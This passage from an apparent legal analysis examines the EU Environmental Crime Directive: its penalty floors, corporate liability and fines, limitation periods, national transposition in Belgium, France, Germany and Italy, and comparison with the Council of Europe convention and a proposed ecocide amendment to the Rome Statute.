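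The Directive's ranking of penalties is not fully consistent. The ten-year floor covers only nine of the twenty points in Article 3(2), and pollution from ships is not among them. An illegal discharge from a tanker therefore has a floor of five years if it kills someone, but eight years if it destroys a coastal ecosystem. The ten-year floor also adds less to national law than it seems to, because every member state already punishes homicide, and recital 30 allows states to rely on those provisions for environmental offences that cause a death. A state without an ecocide law has no equivalent general crime of destroying an ecosystem.

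Kert (2025), a professor of criminal law in Vienna, disagrees with Pereira and argues in *European Union requirements regarding criminal law and civil and administrative sanctions* that floors this high are unnecessary. He compares them with the four-year floor the EU sets for fraud against its own budget. Austrian law has no eight-year maximum, so Austria's legislature has to fit the new offence into a scale designed without one. An environmental offence may then carry a heavier penalty than other crimes that Austrians consider equally serious. Kert would accept such distortions if they made cross-border prosecutions possible, but no EU rule on mutual assistance requires a maximum of ten years.

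Pereira and Kert are partly answering different questions, since Pereira is concerned with what the penalties express about the value of nature and Kert with whether they prevent crime. Pereira has a point on the first question, because a discharge that destroys a large river's ecosystem can do more lasting harm than many offences with higher maximum sentences. But few courts are likely to sentence anyone to eight years, let alone ten, so the gap between those maximums would seldom change the time an offender serves. It has a bigger effect on how long prosecutors have to bring a case.

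Article 5(3) lists other measures that states may make available against individuals. Courts could order an offender to restore the environment, or to pay compensation if the damage is irreversible. They could also bar an executive from holding a similar post, withdraw permits or temporarily ban the offender from running for public office. The Commission wanted the whole list to be compulsory, but the Council insisted that it be optional.

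### When a company is liable

Under Article 6, a company can be liable in two situations, both of which require that someone committed the offence for its benefit.

Article 6(1) covers offences committed by someone with a leading position in the company, meaning the power to represent it, take decisions on its behalf or exercise control within it. For example, if the director of a chemical plant orders an illegal discharge to save on disposal costs, the company is liable.

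Under Article 6(2), a company is also liable when poor supervision by someone in a leading position made it possible for a more junior person to commit the offence. For example, if a foreman discharges waste to meet a cost target and the director never checked where the waste was going, the company is liable even if the director didn't know about the discharge.

The supervision rule matters for qualified offences because the person who acted intentionally need not be the person who ran the company badly. Suppose a foreman knew that waste would probably destroy a wetland and accepted this. The foreman has committed a qualified offence, and the company can be liable for it even if its directors were merely careless. But if nobody in the company accepted the likelihood of the damage, there is no qualified offence for which the company could be liable. Large companies often divide information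 among many people. An engineer may know that a tank is corroded, while an ecologist knows how fragile the wetland is and a manager decides to postpone repairs. Article 6 has no rule for combining their knowledge.

A company is liable only if the offence benefits it. This condition is met if a waste company's driver dumps a load in a forest to save the company the disposal fee, but not if the driver keeps the fee, because that cheats the company.

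Under Article 6(3), prosecuting a company does not rule out criminal proceedings against individuals who commit, incite or assist an offence, including the people who run the company. The Parliament wanted the article to mention corporate board members, but negotiators moved the reference to recital 38, which includes them where "the conditions for criminal liability are met". Sitting on the board therefore does not in itself make a director guilty of a discharge they knew nothing about.

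The penalties for companies need not be criminal. Some member states do not recognise corporate criminal liability, and under recital 33 they may use non-criminal penalties of equivalent severity. In such a state, a company that had destroyed an ecosystem could pay an administrative fine without being convicted of a crime. That would disappoint campaigners for an ecocide crime. It also might not make the case much easier for the authorities, because, as Kert points out, some sanctions are so punitive that the safeguards of criminal law apply even if the legislature does not call them criminal.

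### Public bodies

The Directive's definition of a legal person excludes states, public bodies exercising state authority and public international organisations. A water authority exercises state authority when it issues an unlawful permit, so the Directive does not require the state to make it liable. A state-owned company that mines and sells coal is not excluded merely because the state owns it, since ownership does not by itself give the company public authority.

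A municipal sewage works is harder to classify. It provides a public service, and the municipality may run it directly rather than through a company. But treating sewage is not obviously an exercise of state authority the way issuing a permit is. The Directive does not define the exercise of state authority, so unless the legislature settles the question, national courts will have to decide such cases with guidance from the Court of Justice.

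The usual argument for excluding public bodies from the directive's liability rules is that fining them mostly moves taxpayers' money from one budget to another. That argument does not apply to an order to restore a river. The exclusion does not cover officials as individuals, and a state can choose to treat an official's involvement as an aggravating circumstance under Article 8(d). States can also choose to make the public bodies themselves liable.

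### Calculating the fines

Article 7(3) sets minimum levels for the maximum fine on companies. For offences whose maximum prison term must be at least five years, the maximum fine must be at least 5% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €40 million. For those whose maximum term must be at least three years, it must be at least 3% of turnover or €24 million. Each member state chooses between the percentage and the fixed sum when it transposes the Directive, and does not have to apply whichever is higher in a given case.

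The two methods give the same result only for a company with a turnover of €800 million, because 5% of that is €40 million.

| Worldwide turnover | Required maximum at 5% | Required maximum as a fixed sum | Fixed sum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | €1 million | €40 million | 200% |
| €800 million | €40 million | €40 million | 5% |
| €20 billion | €1 billion | €40 million | 0.2% |

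For the less heavily punished offences, the methods also meet at €800 million. At €20 billion, they give €600 million and €24 million.

Small companies would rarely pay anything near the fixed maximum, because Article 7(3) requires fines to be proportionate to the company's finances and recital 35 reserves the highest fines for financially strong companies. The maximum matters much more for large companies. If national law sets it at €40 million, a court cannot impose more, even if it considers €500 million proportionate to the offence and the company could easily pay.

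The Commission had proposed only the percentages. The Parliament wanted the maximum fine for every offence to be at least 10% of a company's average worldwide turnover over three years, or €2 billion for a company with a steady turnover of €20 billion. The Council added the fixed sums. Pereira suggests this was because some states do not generally base fines on turnover, or because the Council considered the percentages potentially disproportionate, but adds that some observers might see the change as an attempt to weaken the text. The Greens and their allies in the European Parliament (Greens/EFA) objected in *A victory in the fight against environmental crime* that fixed sums will lead to "absurd situations" because they ignore a company's finances.

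This is a fair criticism of the cap for large companies, but the Council's option still requires a big change in some countries. In Austria, for example, according to Kert, the highest fine for a company was about €5 million, an eighth of the new fixed sum.

EU law on other subjects avoids the problem. The EU's cybersecurity directive requires that one category of companies face a maximum fine of at least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, "whichever is higher" (*The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €280 million. A member state could therefore comply with both directives while setting that company's maximum fine for poor cybersecurity seven times as high as its maximum fine for illegal pollution.

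The cybersecurity directive also counts the turnover of the whole "undertaking" to which the company belongs, which can be a corporate group. The Commission's 2021 proposal left this point open with the wording "legal person [/undertaking]", but the adopted Directive refers only to the legal person. If a group with a turnover of €20 billion runs a polluting factory through a subsidiary with a turnover of €100 million, the required maximum for the subsidiary under the percentage method is €5 million rather than €1 billion. A state can avoid this lower maximum by basing the fine on the group's turnover. The parent company would face its own fine only if it were also liable under Article 6.

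New companies pose a similar difficulty because they may have no turnover in the relevant year. States may make special rules for such cases, and recital 34 allows those rules to set fixed sums below €40 million.

Inflation reduces the value of the fixed sums. If prices rise by 3% a year, €40 million loses about a quarter of its value in ten years, whereas a fine based on a percentage of turnover tends to rise with prices. Recital 35 only invites states to review their figures regularly.

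The figures in Article 7(3) apply "at least" to companies liable under Article 6(1), where a person in a leading position committed the offence. For companies liable through poor supervision under Article 6(2), the state must provide for a fine, but it need only ensure that the penalties are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". A company whose directors failed to supervise staff could therefore face a much lower maximum fine than one whose directors ordered the offence. This may reflect a difference in blame, but it could also encourage directors to leave illegal decisions to their subordinates.

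### Heavier penalties for qualified offences

Article 7(4) requires states to punish companies more severely for qualified offences than for underlying ones, but it does not specify how much more. Unlike the figures in Article 7(3), this rule covers both forms of company liability.

Under Recital 37, states can raise the fine above the level in Article 7(3), provide for some other heavier penalty, or combine the two. For example, a state might keep the maximum fine at €40 million for all offences but allow courts to close a plant or dissolve a company only after a qualified offence.

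A state that raised the maximum fine for companies from €40 million to €41 million would satisfy the directive's literal wording. The Commission could object that so small an increase was not dissuasive but, as under the 2008 directive, it would have no figure to support its case. The Court of Justice can check whether a state's maximum prison sentence for individuals reaches eight years, but for companies it can easily check only whether there is any increase.

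Which penalty a state must exceed is also uncertain when the underlying offence belongs to the lower band. For habitat destruction, a state using the fixed-sum method must normally set a maximum fine of at least €24 million. Recital 37 suggests that €30 million would be too low for the qualified version, because it says that the penalties should be more severe than those for the "other criminal offences defined in this Directive", which include the €40 million offences. A government might nevertheless argue that €30 million is enough because it exceeds €24 million.

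Fines are the only penalty that every state must make available against companies. Article 7(2) lists ten others that states may add, including exclusion from public funding, judicial supervision, closure of the establishment used for the offence and an obligation to set up a system for complying with environmental standards. Leaving these measures optional is an odd choice because, according to recital 31, they are commonly thought to work better than fines, particularly against companies.

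Article 10 requires states to enable confiscation of proceeds from the offences. This could matter more than the fine if a company has made a large profit. The Commission's proposal would also have required states to take illegal profits into account when setting a company's fine, but the adopted Article 7 contains no such rule.

### Time limits and hidden damage

A limitation period is the time within which the authorities must act on an offence. Article 11 links the minimum length of this period to the maximum prison sentence for the offence.

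| Maximum prison term for the offence | Minimum limitation period |
|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 10 years |
| At least 5 years | 5 years |
| At least 3 years | 3 years |

A state that sets the maximum sentence for a qualified offence at eight years, the lowest level allowed, need only provide a limitation period of five years. If it sets the maximum at ten years, the required limitation period rises to ten years. Pereira's preferred floor of ten years for the maximum sentence would thus have given prosecutors more time as well as expressing stronger condemnation. However, Article 11(4) lets states shorten the ten-year limitation period to as little as five years if specified acts, such as a step in the investigation, can interrupt or suspend it.

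The limitation period normally runs from the commission of the offence, not from its discovery, which favours polluters whose damage stays hidden. At the Miteni plant in Veneto, for example, the authorities did not find the widespread contamination until 2013. Suppose the Directive's minimum rules had applied there and a manager had illegally released a batch of chemicals in 2005. If the period ran from the day of the release, the manager would have been safe from prosecution in 2010, three years before the discovery.

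National law may give prosecutors more time. A court might treat years of releases as one continuing offence, or hold that a qualified offence is not complete until the catastrophic damage occurs. Neither approach is certain to help, because the damage may go undetected for years.

The Parliament wanted the limitation period to run from the discovery of the offence. A November 2023 draft included both options, "[committed/discovered]", and the negotiators eventually chose commission. Recital 50 allows states to start the period when the offence is detected, provided that national law clearly determines that moment. States can also choose to have no limitation periods.

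The reasons for a time limit are that witnesses forget, documents disappear, and people should not have to defend decades-old decisions without the evidence. These reasons are weaker for large-scale pollution, where the chemicals remain in the ground and companies often keep records of what they produced. A limitation period that runs from detection seems better suited to qualified offences, perhaps with a longer absolute limit to protect defendants from very old charges.

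### Heavier penalties or likelier detection

The Directive is based on the assumption that higher penalties will help to deter environmental crime. In the standard economic model, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, an offender compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty, the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion can save €10 million by illegally dumping waste, and courts always impose the maximum fine. If the maximum is €40 million, the expected fine exceeds the saving only if the chance of punishment is above 25%. If the maximum is 5% of turnover (€1 billion), the chance only has to be above 1%. Confiscating the €10 million as well would lower the 25% threshold to 20%. Deterring a large company therefore depends far more on detection if a state chooses the fixed sum.

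The model does not account for how seldom courts impose the maximum, or for the possibility that a company worries more about its reputation or its permits than about a fine. The manager who decides to dump the waste may expect to leave the company before anyone finds it. A fine larger than a company's assets also adds no deterrence unless someone else has to pay the excess. Prison sentences address some of these problems by punishing the decision-maker, but Kert points out that a company can replace an imprisoned director with another who continues the same practices. Kert therefore thinks that requiring a company to set up a compliance system may protect the environment better than imprisoning its director.

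Kert mainly argues that prompt prosecution matters more than a higher maximum sentence. In recent years, Austria has had no more than ten convictions a year for environmental offences. In the latest year for which Kert gives figures, there were five for the main intentional offence and one for its negligent counterpart, out of about 26,500 criminal convictions in all. Many cases concern farmers who use too much fertiliser or small firms that spill chemicals, while large-scale pollution very rarely reaches the courts.

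These numbers make it plausible that an Austrian company has little to fear from a higher maximum penalty. However, they do not measure deterrence, because nobody knows how many offences went undetected, and they cannot show how companies would respond to more inspections. The Commission's review of the 2008 directive found that there were few cases and that the penalties imposed were too low to dissuade, according to a Council note published by EU Monitor. Because both weaknesses were present, the review cannot establish which did more to undermine the law.

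A proper test would compare similar companies whose expected penalties changed while their chance of detection stayed the same, and others whose chance of detection changed while their expected penalties did not. Without such a comparison, the case for prioritising detection rests mainly on the low number of convictions. It is still the stronger case for countries like Austria, because doubling the maximum sentence affects only the few offenders who reach a court, and perhaps only those who would have received the old maximum.

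Other measures in the Directive could also make detection more likely. Article 13 requires effective investigative tools, which, according to recital 53, could include intercepting communications, covert surveillance and monitoring bank accounts. Under Article 14, people who report offences or provide evidence have access to support during criminal proceedings. This may be particularly useful against companies, since employees often learn of an illegal discharge long before an inspector does. In *The Creation of an Autonomous Environmental Crime*, Faure expects that the new penalty levels and the collection of statistics may substantially improve enforcement.

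The statistics that Article 22 requires from states will cover registered offences, dismissed cases, prosecutions, convictions and penalties, with separate figures for individuals and companies. States do not have to report the number of inspections. If convictions rise after 2026, researchers will need inspection figures from other sources to tell whether companies are committing more offences or authorities are detecting more.

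## What member states have enacted

On 15 July 2026, eight weeks after the transposition deadline, the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 member states over the Directive, according to Green Savers' *Bruxelas processa Lisboa e outras 22 capitais* (2026). Denmark and Ireland are not bound by the Directive, and Bulgaria and Italy are the only other states not listed in the Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*.

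The Commission's complaint against the 23 states was that they had not notified measures "fully transposing" the Directive, so some may have passed most of the required rules and others none. The number does not suggest special hostility to environmental criminal law. The same notice covered fifteen directives, and the Commission opened cases against all 27 member states over the energy performance of buildings and against 22 over standards for equality bodies.

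Staying off the list does not prove that a state has good law or enforces it. For example, selling goods linked to deforestation is an underlying offence, and a state needs an authority to check for it. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) describes a separate case against Bulgaria, which had named authorities for every commodity covered by the EU's deforestation rules except rubber. Greece, Malta and Poland, which are also on the July list, faced similar complaints.

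### From a formal notice to a fine

The July letters of formal notice gave each government two months to reply and finish its law. Since that period ended in mid-September 2026, the Commission has been able to issue a reasoned opinion to any state whose reply does not satisfy it. The opinion sets out the alleged breach and a final deadline. After that, the Commission can take the state to the Court of Justice.

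Normally, the Court can impose a financial penalty on a member state only if the state fails to comply with an earlier judgment establishing the breach. But if a state does not notify its transposition of a directive like this one, Article 260(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Commission to ask for a lump sum, a daily penalty or both in the first case.

Even the EU's faster procedure for fining states that miss a directive's deadline takes years. The deadline for the whistleblower directive was December 2021, and in March 2025 the Court ordered Germany to pay €34 million for missing it. At the same pace, the first fines over the Environmental Crime Directive would come in the summer of 2029. A state that notifies a complete but faulty law is harder to fine, because the faster procedure is meant for missing measures. If a parliament defined "long-lasting"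 damage as damage lasting fifty years, the Commission would probably have to bring two cases before the Court could impose a fine.

Some governments were still far from transposing the Directive in autumn 2026. In Observador's *Diretiva sobre criminalidade ambiental por transferir há seis meses* (25 November 2026), the Portuguese environmental group Zero complained that Portugal had not transposed it six months after the deadline. Portugal was still applying its law based on the 2008 directive, which has no tier for catastrophic damage.

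Austria had similar trouble. At a conference in Vienna in September, Brigitte Rom of the justice ministry listed the difficulties as staffing, assigning clear responsibilities, and relating EU requirements appropriately to national criminal law (APA-OTS's *Brennpunkt EUmweltstrafrecht* (2026)). The last difficulty is similar to Kert's objection that the new maximum sentences do not fit Austria's sentencing scale.

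Croatia seems to be using its delay to go further. *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening*, a tracker run by the campaign group Stop Ecocide International, reports that the Croatian government approved a proposal for an ecocide law in September. It also reports that a party in Denmark's governing coalition had adopted ecocide law as its policy, although the Directive does not apply in Denmark.

### Belgium and France use the word

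The Promise Institute Europe's *EU Environmental Crime Directive Deadline* (2026) calls Belgium the first member state to criminalise ecocide. France added the term "ecocide" to its Environmental Code in August 2021, two and a half years before Belgium's law, so Belgium was first only if the French offence is not counted. The institute describes the French offence as lower-level. Both countries are on the Commission's list.

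Belgium's new Penal Code, adopted in February 2024 and due to take effect in April 2026, makes ecocide a separate crime. A person commits ecocide by deliberately committing an unlawful act or omission that causes serious, widespread and long-term damage to the environment, knowing that it causes such damage. The maximum prison term is twenty years, two and a half times what the Directive requires for a qualified offence.

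Belgium's crime of ecocide covers only conduct that breaches federal law or an international instrument that binds the federal authorities, unless the conduct took place outside Belgium. This limits the crime's reach because Belgium's three regions make most of its environmental law, while the federal government keeps subjects such as the North Sea and nuclear safety. A ship's officer who illegally dumps chemicals off Ostend could be guilty of ecocide, but a factory manager who destroys a Flemish river in breach of a Flemish permit probably could not, because the broken rule is regional. To transpose the Directive fully, Belgium also needs regional legislation.

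Belgium's damage test also differs from Article 3(3). The damage must be severe, widespread and long-term, and destroying an ecosystem or a protected habitat is not enough on its own. The complete loss of a small protected bog would therefore probably not be ecocide in Belgium.

Article L. 231-3 of France's Environmental Code renames two existing offences, on pollution and on waste, as ecocide when the offender acted intentionally and caused serious and lasting harm to health, plants, animals, or the quality of air, soil or water. Harm is lasting if it is likely to continue for at least seven years. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. Although ecocide has its own name in French law, it is structured as an aggravated form of older offences, like the Directive's qualified offence.

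French law makes prosecution easier than the Directive requires in several ways. The harm need not be widespread, and the limitation period runs from the discovery of the damage rather than from the act. The maximum sentence is five years for someone who caused the same pollution through a manifestly deliberate breach of a duty of care but did not intend the offence. The Directive requires no comparable sentence for catastrophic damage caused unintentionally.

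The Environmental Code also has a lesser offence, with a maximum of three years in prison, for certain breaches that expose the environment to an immediate risk of serious and lasting harm. This is close to the two-stage model that the Working Group on the National Criminalisation of Ecocide recommended, though three years is a mild maximum penalty for creating such a risk.

The French ecocide law is narrower than Article 3(3) of the Directive, which applies to all twenty underlying offences, including damage to habitats, wildlife trade and excessive water abstraction. Bulldozing a protected wetland in France, for example, is not ecocide under Article L. 231-3, even if the wetland is completely destroyed, because it involves neither discharging a pollutant nor mishandling waste.

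### Italy and Germany amend older offences

Among the member states whose law is well documented, Italy came closest to meeting the deadline. Its transposing decree, *Decreto legislativo 21 aprile 2026, n. 81* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2026), appeared on 18 May and took effect on 2 June, twelve days after the deadline.

Italy's parliament told the government to adapt the Criminal Code's existing chapter on environmental crimes, including its aggravating circumstances, according to the Chamber of Deputies' dossier on the draft decree. The decree accordingly rewrites the offence of environmental pollution, adds an offence of trading in polluting products and defines when conduct is unlawful. Penalties now depend on the environmental harm, whether it is reversible and how much the offender gained, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The transposition into Italy of Directive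 (EU) 2024/1203*.

Italy could take this route because it already had a crime for catastrophes. Since 2015, its Criminal Code has punished "environmental disaster" with five to fifteen years in prison. The offence covers irreversible alteration of an ecosystem's balance, and alteration that only exceptional and particularly costly measures can undo. It also covers harm to public safety arising from the extent of the damage or the number of people exposed. Article 3(3) does not include this last form. Causing a disaster through negligence is also a crime, with the penalty reduced by one third to two thirds.

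The Italian offence depends on how hard the damage would be to reverse, whereas under the Directive how long it lasts also counts. The two tests usually give the same result, but they differ where an ecosystem would recover on its own after fifteen years and nobody could reasonably speed this up. Such damage is probably long-lasting under the Directive, but a defence lawyer in Italy could dispute whether it is irreversible or requires exceptional measures. How well the decree closes that gap matters more than whether it mentions ecocide.

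In Germany, the justice ministry presented its draft on 16 October 2025. The cabinet adopted it on 29 April 2026, with changes that the federal bar describes as not inconsiderable (Bundesrechtsanwaltskammer, 2026). The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), reached the Bundestag on 26 May, five days after the directive's transposition deadline. Members first debated it on 11 June, as announced in *Richtlinie zum strafrechtlichen Schutz der Umwelt* (Hausding, 2026), and the legal affairs committee held a hearing in early July.

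The bill was still before parliament later that month, when the criminal lawyers Petzsche and Bohn assessed it in *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht* (2026). They are not very worried about the delay, which followed the collapse of a coalition and an early election. Germany transposed the EU's directive on human trafficking more than three years late, and finished transposing a 2017 directive on terrorism only in early 2026.

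The German government says in the version of its bill sent to the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, that German law already contains many of the required elements (Bundesregierung). This is partly true for catastrophic damage. Section 330(1) of the Criminal Code allows up to ten years in prison for especially serious cases of intentional environmental crime. These include permanent harm to water, soil or a protected area, or harm that can be undone only with extraordinary effort or after a long time. But section 330(1) is a sentencing rule, not a separate offence.

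The bill appears to create an offence, as the Directive requires. Petzsche and Bohn list section 330(2) among the provisions that will refer to damage to ecosystems. In the existing code, that paragraph contains true aggravated offences, such as an environmental crime that puts someone's life in danger.

The most doubtful part of the bill is its definition of an ecosystem as a functional unit "of at least medium size". The Directive has no such limit, and its preamble excludes only very small units such as an anthill or a tree stump. Petzsche and Bohn think courts can reconcile the two by reading the German phrase narrowly, but would prefer the Bundestag to delete the phrase. There is particular reason to delete it for qualified offences, because Article 3(3) protects an ecosystem of considerable size or environmental value. A tiny spring with a snail found nowhere else could therefore qualify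 on value alone, but it might not be an ecosystem under a literal reading of the German bill.

In a June 2026 motion, Germany's opposition Left Party accused the government of breaching its duty to transpose the Directive on time (Fahl, Pantisano and colleagues, *Unsere Zukunft schützen*). The Greens, also in opposition, tabled their own proposals, and both parties called for a free-standing crime of ecocide (Stop Ecocide International, *German parties push for new crime of ecocide*). Petzsche and Bohn would leave a true crime of ecocide to international law, but they regard the qualified offence as significant progress because it recognises that some pollution does systemic and long-term harm.

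### How uniform are the penalties?

The table compares the four countries' main offences for catastrophic damage before transposition. These offences were still the starting point in Belgium, France and Germany when the Commission sent its letters, while Italy had just amended its law.

| | Belgium | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Free-standing ecocide | Ecocide, built on pollution and waste offences | Sentencing rule for especially serious cases | Separate crime of environmental disaster |
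| Damage | Serious, widespread and long-term | Serious, and likely to last seven years | Permanent, or removable only with extraordinary effort or after a long time | Irreversible, or reversible only by exceptional measures; or harm to public safety |
| Fault | Deliberate act, with knowledge of the damage | Intention | Intention, including conditional intent | Intention; lower penalty for negligence |
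| Maximum prison term | 20 years | 10 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum company fine | €1.6 million | €22.5 million, or more if the offence was profitable | €10 million, or more to remove profits | About €1.55 million on the ordinary scale |

All four maximum prison terms already exceeded the eight years the Directive requires, so this requirement hardly changes the law for the worst pollution in these countries. It affects offences that the older crimes do not cover more, such as the destruction of a habitat in France.

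Belgium has the longest prison term but almost the lowest company fine, at €1.6 million. The Directive's fixed-sum option requires €40 million even for an ordinary illegal discharge. France's standard maximum is a little over half that sum. Italy calculates company fines in units, normally up to 1,000 units of at most €1,549 each, so it could not reach the required level without a special rule. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Italy's 2026 decree extended the list of environmental crimes for which companies are liable.

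The Directive lets each state choose either a percentage of turnover or a fixed sum as its ceiling on fines, so transposition should bring fines closer together but not make them equal. The Promise Institute Europe instead describes the limit as 5% of turnover or €40 million, "whichever is higher", which would have produced more uniform law. Petzsche and Bohn count the choice of ceiling among the German bill's missed opportunities.

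Member states' definitions of damage will probably continue to differ more than their fines, because a government can check its maximum fine against a figure in the Directive but can argue for years that its own wording means the same as "widespread" or "long-lasting". An oil company operating in all four countries would face four different tests for the same spill, at least until the Court of Justice rules on the Directive's terms.

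### WWF's review of ten states

WWF's *Environmental Crime Directive* (2026) offers a wider comparison, but of a different part of the law. Between April 2025 and February 2026, WWF compared legislation in Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, France, Germany, Italy, Romania, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden with the Directive. Three law firms did the initial work without charge. The reviewers scored each country on 47 questions, giving no, half or full credit for each.

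No country was fully aligned with the 2024 directive. WWF found that states generally had adequate rules on aiding and abetting, aggravating circumstances and limitation periods, but not on the offences themselves, company penalties or the protection of people who report environmental crime. Some gaps had existed since the 2008 directive. Italy, for instance, had no provision on serious negligence for wildlife crime, and several other countries had only partial ones.

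| Subject | Shortcomings WWF found |
|---|---|
| Prison terms for wildlife crime | Maximum below three years for some or all offences in Austria, Italy, Romania, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden; only fines for disturbing protected species in France |
| Company fines | Below the Directive's level in all ten states |
| Damage within the state from an act abroad | No clear jurisdiction in Bulgaria or Spain |
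| Crimes committed abroad by the state's own nationals | Must also be a crime in the other country under the law of Austria, Croatia, France, Germany and Romania; strict conditions in Italy and Spain |

The gaps in jurisdiction could matter in a catastrophe, because rivers carry pollution across borders. If a factory on the Romanian bank of the Danube illegally released a toxin that destroyed a habitat on the Bulgarian side, a Bulgarian prosecutor might have no power to bring the case, even though the Directive requires states to have jurisdiction in that situation.

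Even a state with suitable offences can set the threshold for criminal liability too high. Slovakia assigns a monetary "social value" to each protected species, and its criminal law applies only when the total exceeds a set amount. WWF reports that the values are so low that cases almost never reach it. Austria does better, with published guidance on how much harm to a protected species is significant.

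The review is limited as evidence about qualified offences because it covers only three wildlife and habitat offences, and does not cover how any country punishes catastrophic damage. WWF chose countries where it had offices working on wildlife crime, so the ten countries are not a random sample. The regional report gives ratings by subject rather than the 47 answers, so outsiders cannot easily check the scores. The report is also out of date for Italy, whose decree came two months after the review ended.

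WWF campaigns for stricter law and sometimes treats its preferences as requirements. It says states "must" enact the additional penalties in Article 5, such as withdrawing a licence, although these are optional. It also marks countries down for denying environmental groups procedural rights in criminal cases, whereas the Directive requires such rights only where national law grants them for other crimes. This makes the overall ratings somewhat too harsh, but it does not affect the more concrete findings, such as a maximum sentence below three years, which can be checked in the statute.

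WWF also warned that most of the ten governments had barely begun transposing the Directive by February 2026. The Commission's list five months later included eight of them.

### Prosecutions

Any prosecution under a new transposing law would be at a very early stage. Criminal law does not apply retroactively, so Italian prosecutors can apply the decree's new provisions only to conduct since 2 June 2026. Most other states had not fully transposed the directive by July. Damage from the summer of 2026 has also had little time to become "long-lasting", so a prosecution now would have to involve outright destruction or harm that experts can already predict will persist.

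Large pollution cases take much longer than six months. At the Miteni plant, twelve years passed between the discovery of the contamination and the managers' convictions. For the next few years, prosecutors will probably keep prosecuting most environmental catastrophes under older laws, such as Italy's environmental disaster offence or the German sentencing rule.

There is no EU register of cases from which to tell whether the first prosecution for a qualified offence has begun. Common statistics on prosecutions and convictions will not appear until about 2030, and member states count offences under their own national headings. A prosecution for "environmental disaster" in Italy and one for ecocide in France might concern the same kind of damage without either being recorded as a qualified offence.

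The German justice ministry (BMJV) expected few additional cases, although its reform creates new offences across several fields of law. In its original draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2025), it said the reform could increase the workload of prosecutors and courts "to a small extent" and gave no figure for the cost.

German lawyers disagree about why the numbers are low. Some deny that the country fails to enforce its environmental criminal law. Petzsche and Bohn reply that it is implausible for Germany to have so little environmental crime when such crime was worth an estimated $110 billion to $281 billion worldwide in 2018. The global figure is weak evidence for a single country, since it includes crimes that are far more common elsewhere, and estimates vary. The Commission's July notice gives €80 billion to €230 billion a year and ranks environmental crime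 fourth among organised criminal activities, while Petzsche and Bohn rank it third among all areas of crime. Inspection records and samples of undetected pollution would be better evidence of how many cases German prosecutors are missing.

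## An EU directive or a global treaty against ecocide

The Directive binds 25 states, but rivers, ships and companies carry pollution into many others. Two treaties could extend similar offences to more countries. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on environmental crime for signature in December 2025. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa want to add ecocide to the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC).

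| | Directive | Council of Europe convention | Rome Statute amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopts the text | A qualified majority of the Council and a majority in the European Parliament | The Committee of Ministers, by two-thirds of the votes cast | Two-thirds of all states parties, if they cannot reach consensus |
| Whom it binds | 25 EU states | States that ratify it | States that ratify it |
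| Who prosecutes | National prosecutors | National prosecutors | The ICC's prosecutor, if national authorities are unwilling or unable |
| Companies | Liable | Liable, though possibly only under civil or administrative law | Not liable |
| If a state does nothing | Infringement proceedings and fines | Review by a committee, without fines | No penalty for declining to ratify |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force, but most states are late | Not in force | Proposed, but not adopted |

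EU law has the advantage that a majority of states can bind a minority. Germany abstained in the Council but still has to enact Article 3(3), whereas no state has to accept either treaty.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's member states adopted the *Convention on the Protection of the Environment through Criminal Law* on 14 May 2025, according to Climate Rights International's *Council of Europe Adopts Key Environmental Crimes Convention* (2025). Article 31 of the convention requires states to treat an intentional environmental offence as "particularly serious" if it causes catastrophic damage. The damage test is almost the same as in Article 3(3) of the Directive.

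The word "ecocide" appears only in the preamble, which refers to earlier calls to recognise the crime. Stop Ecocide International's *‘Tantamount to Ecocide’* describes the convention as covering disasters "tantamount to ecocide", but the convention does not contain that phrase.

The convention requires less of states than the Directive in several ways. It sets no figures for prison terms or fines and requires only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", a formula the Commission found hard to enforce under the 2008 directive. It does not require states to punish negligence, and it lacks the Directive's exception for permits that manifestly breach the law. The convention is broader in one respect, because conduct is unlawful if it breaches any domestic law that protects the environment, including laws unrelated to the EU.

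By August 2026, seven states and the EU had signed the convention, but the Dutch Treaty Database listed no ratifications. The convention needs ten ratifications to enter into force, at least eight of them from Council of Europe members, so ratification by all the current signatories would not be enough. All seven states either have to apply the Directive already or would have to if they joined the EU. Cyprus, Latvia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden are EU members, and Moldova and Montenegro are candidates.

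The EU may soon ratify the convention. Agence Europe's *Protection of environment through criminal law* reports that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee backed ratification by 20 votes to two on 3 June 2026. The EU would count towards the ten ratifications but not towards the eight. EU states would continue to apply EU rules among themselves, so the convention would change little in a case between France and Spain but would matter more in one between Romania and Moldova.

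Non-European states that helped to draft the convention may sign it. Others can join only after it is in force and the Committee of Ministers has invited them, and any existing party can block the invitation. eucrim's *CoE opens new convention on environmental crime for signature* describes the convention as open to non-members once it is in force, but does not mention this veto.

A Committee of the Parties will monitor what states do and can give opinions, but it cannot fine a party that never passes the required laws. Disputes go to arbitration only if both sides agree, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. States can also opt out of the duty to establish jurisdiction over offences by their nationals abroad. That would be a serious gap for a country whose companies do most of their mining or drilling overseas.

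### Amending the Rome Statute

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The only one of its crimes that expressly mentions damage to the natural environment is the war crime of launching an attack with clearly excessive effects, which applies only in international armed conflicts. In 2025, the prosecutor's office published a policy on using the existing crimes to address environmental harm. The Assembly of States Parties, where the ICC's member states meet, welcomed the policy in resolution *ICC-ASP/24/Res.6* (2025). But a prosecutor's policy cannot create a crime, and an ordinary oil spill in peacetime remains outside the Court's jurisdiction.

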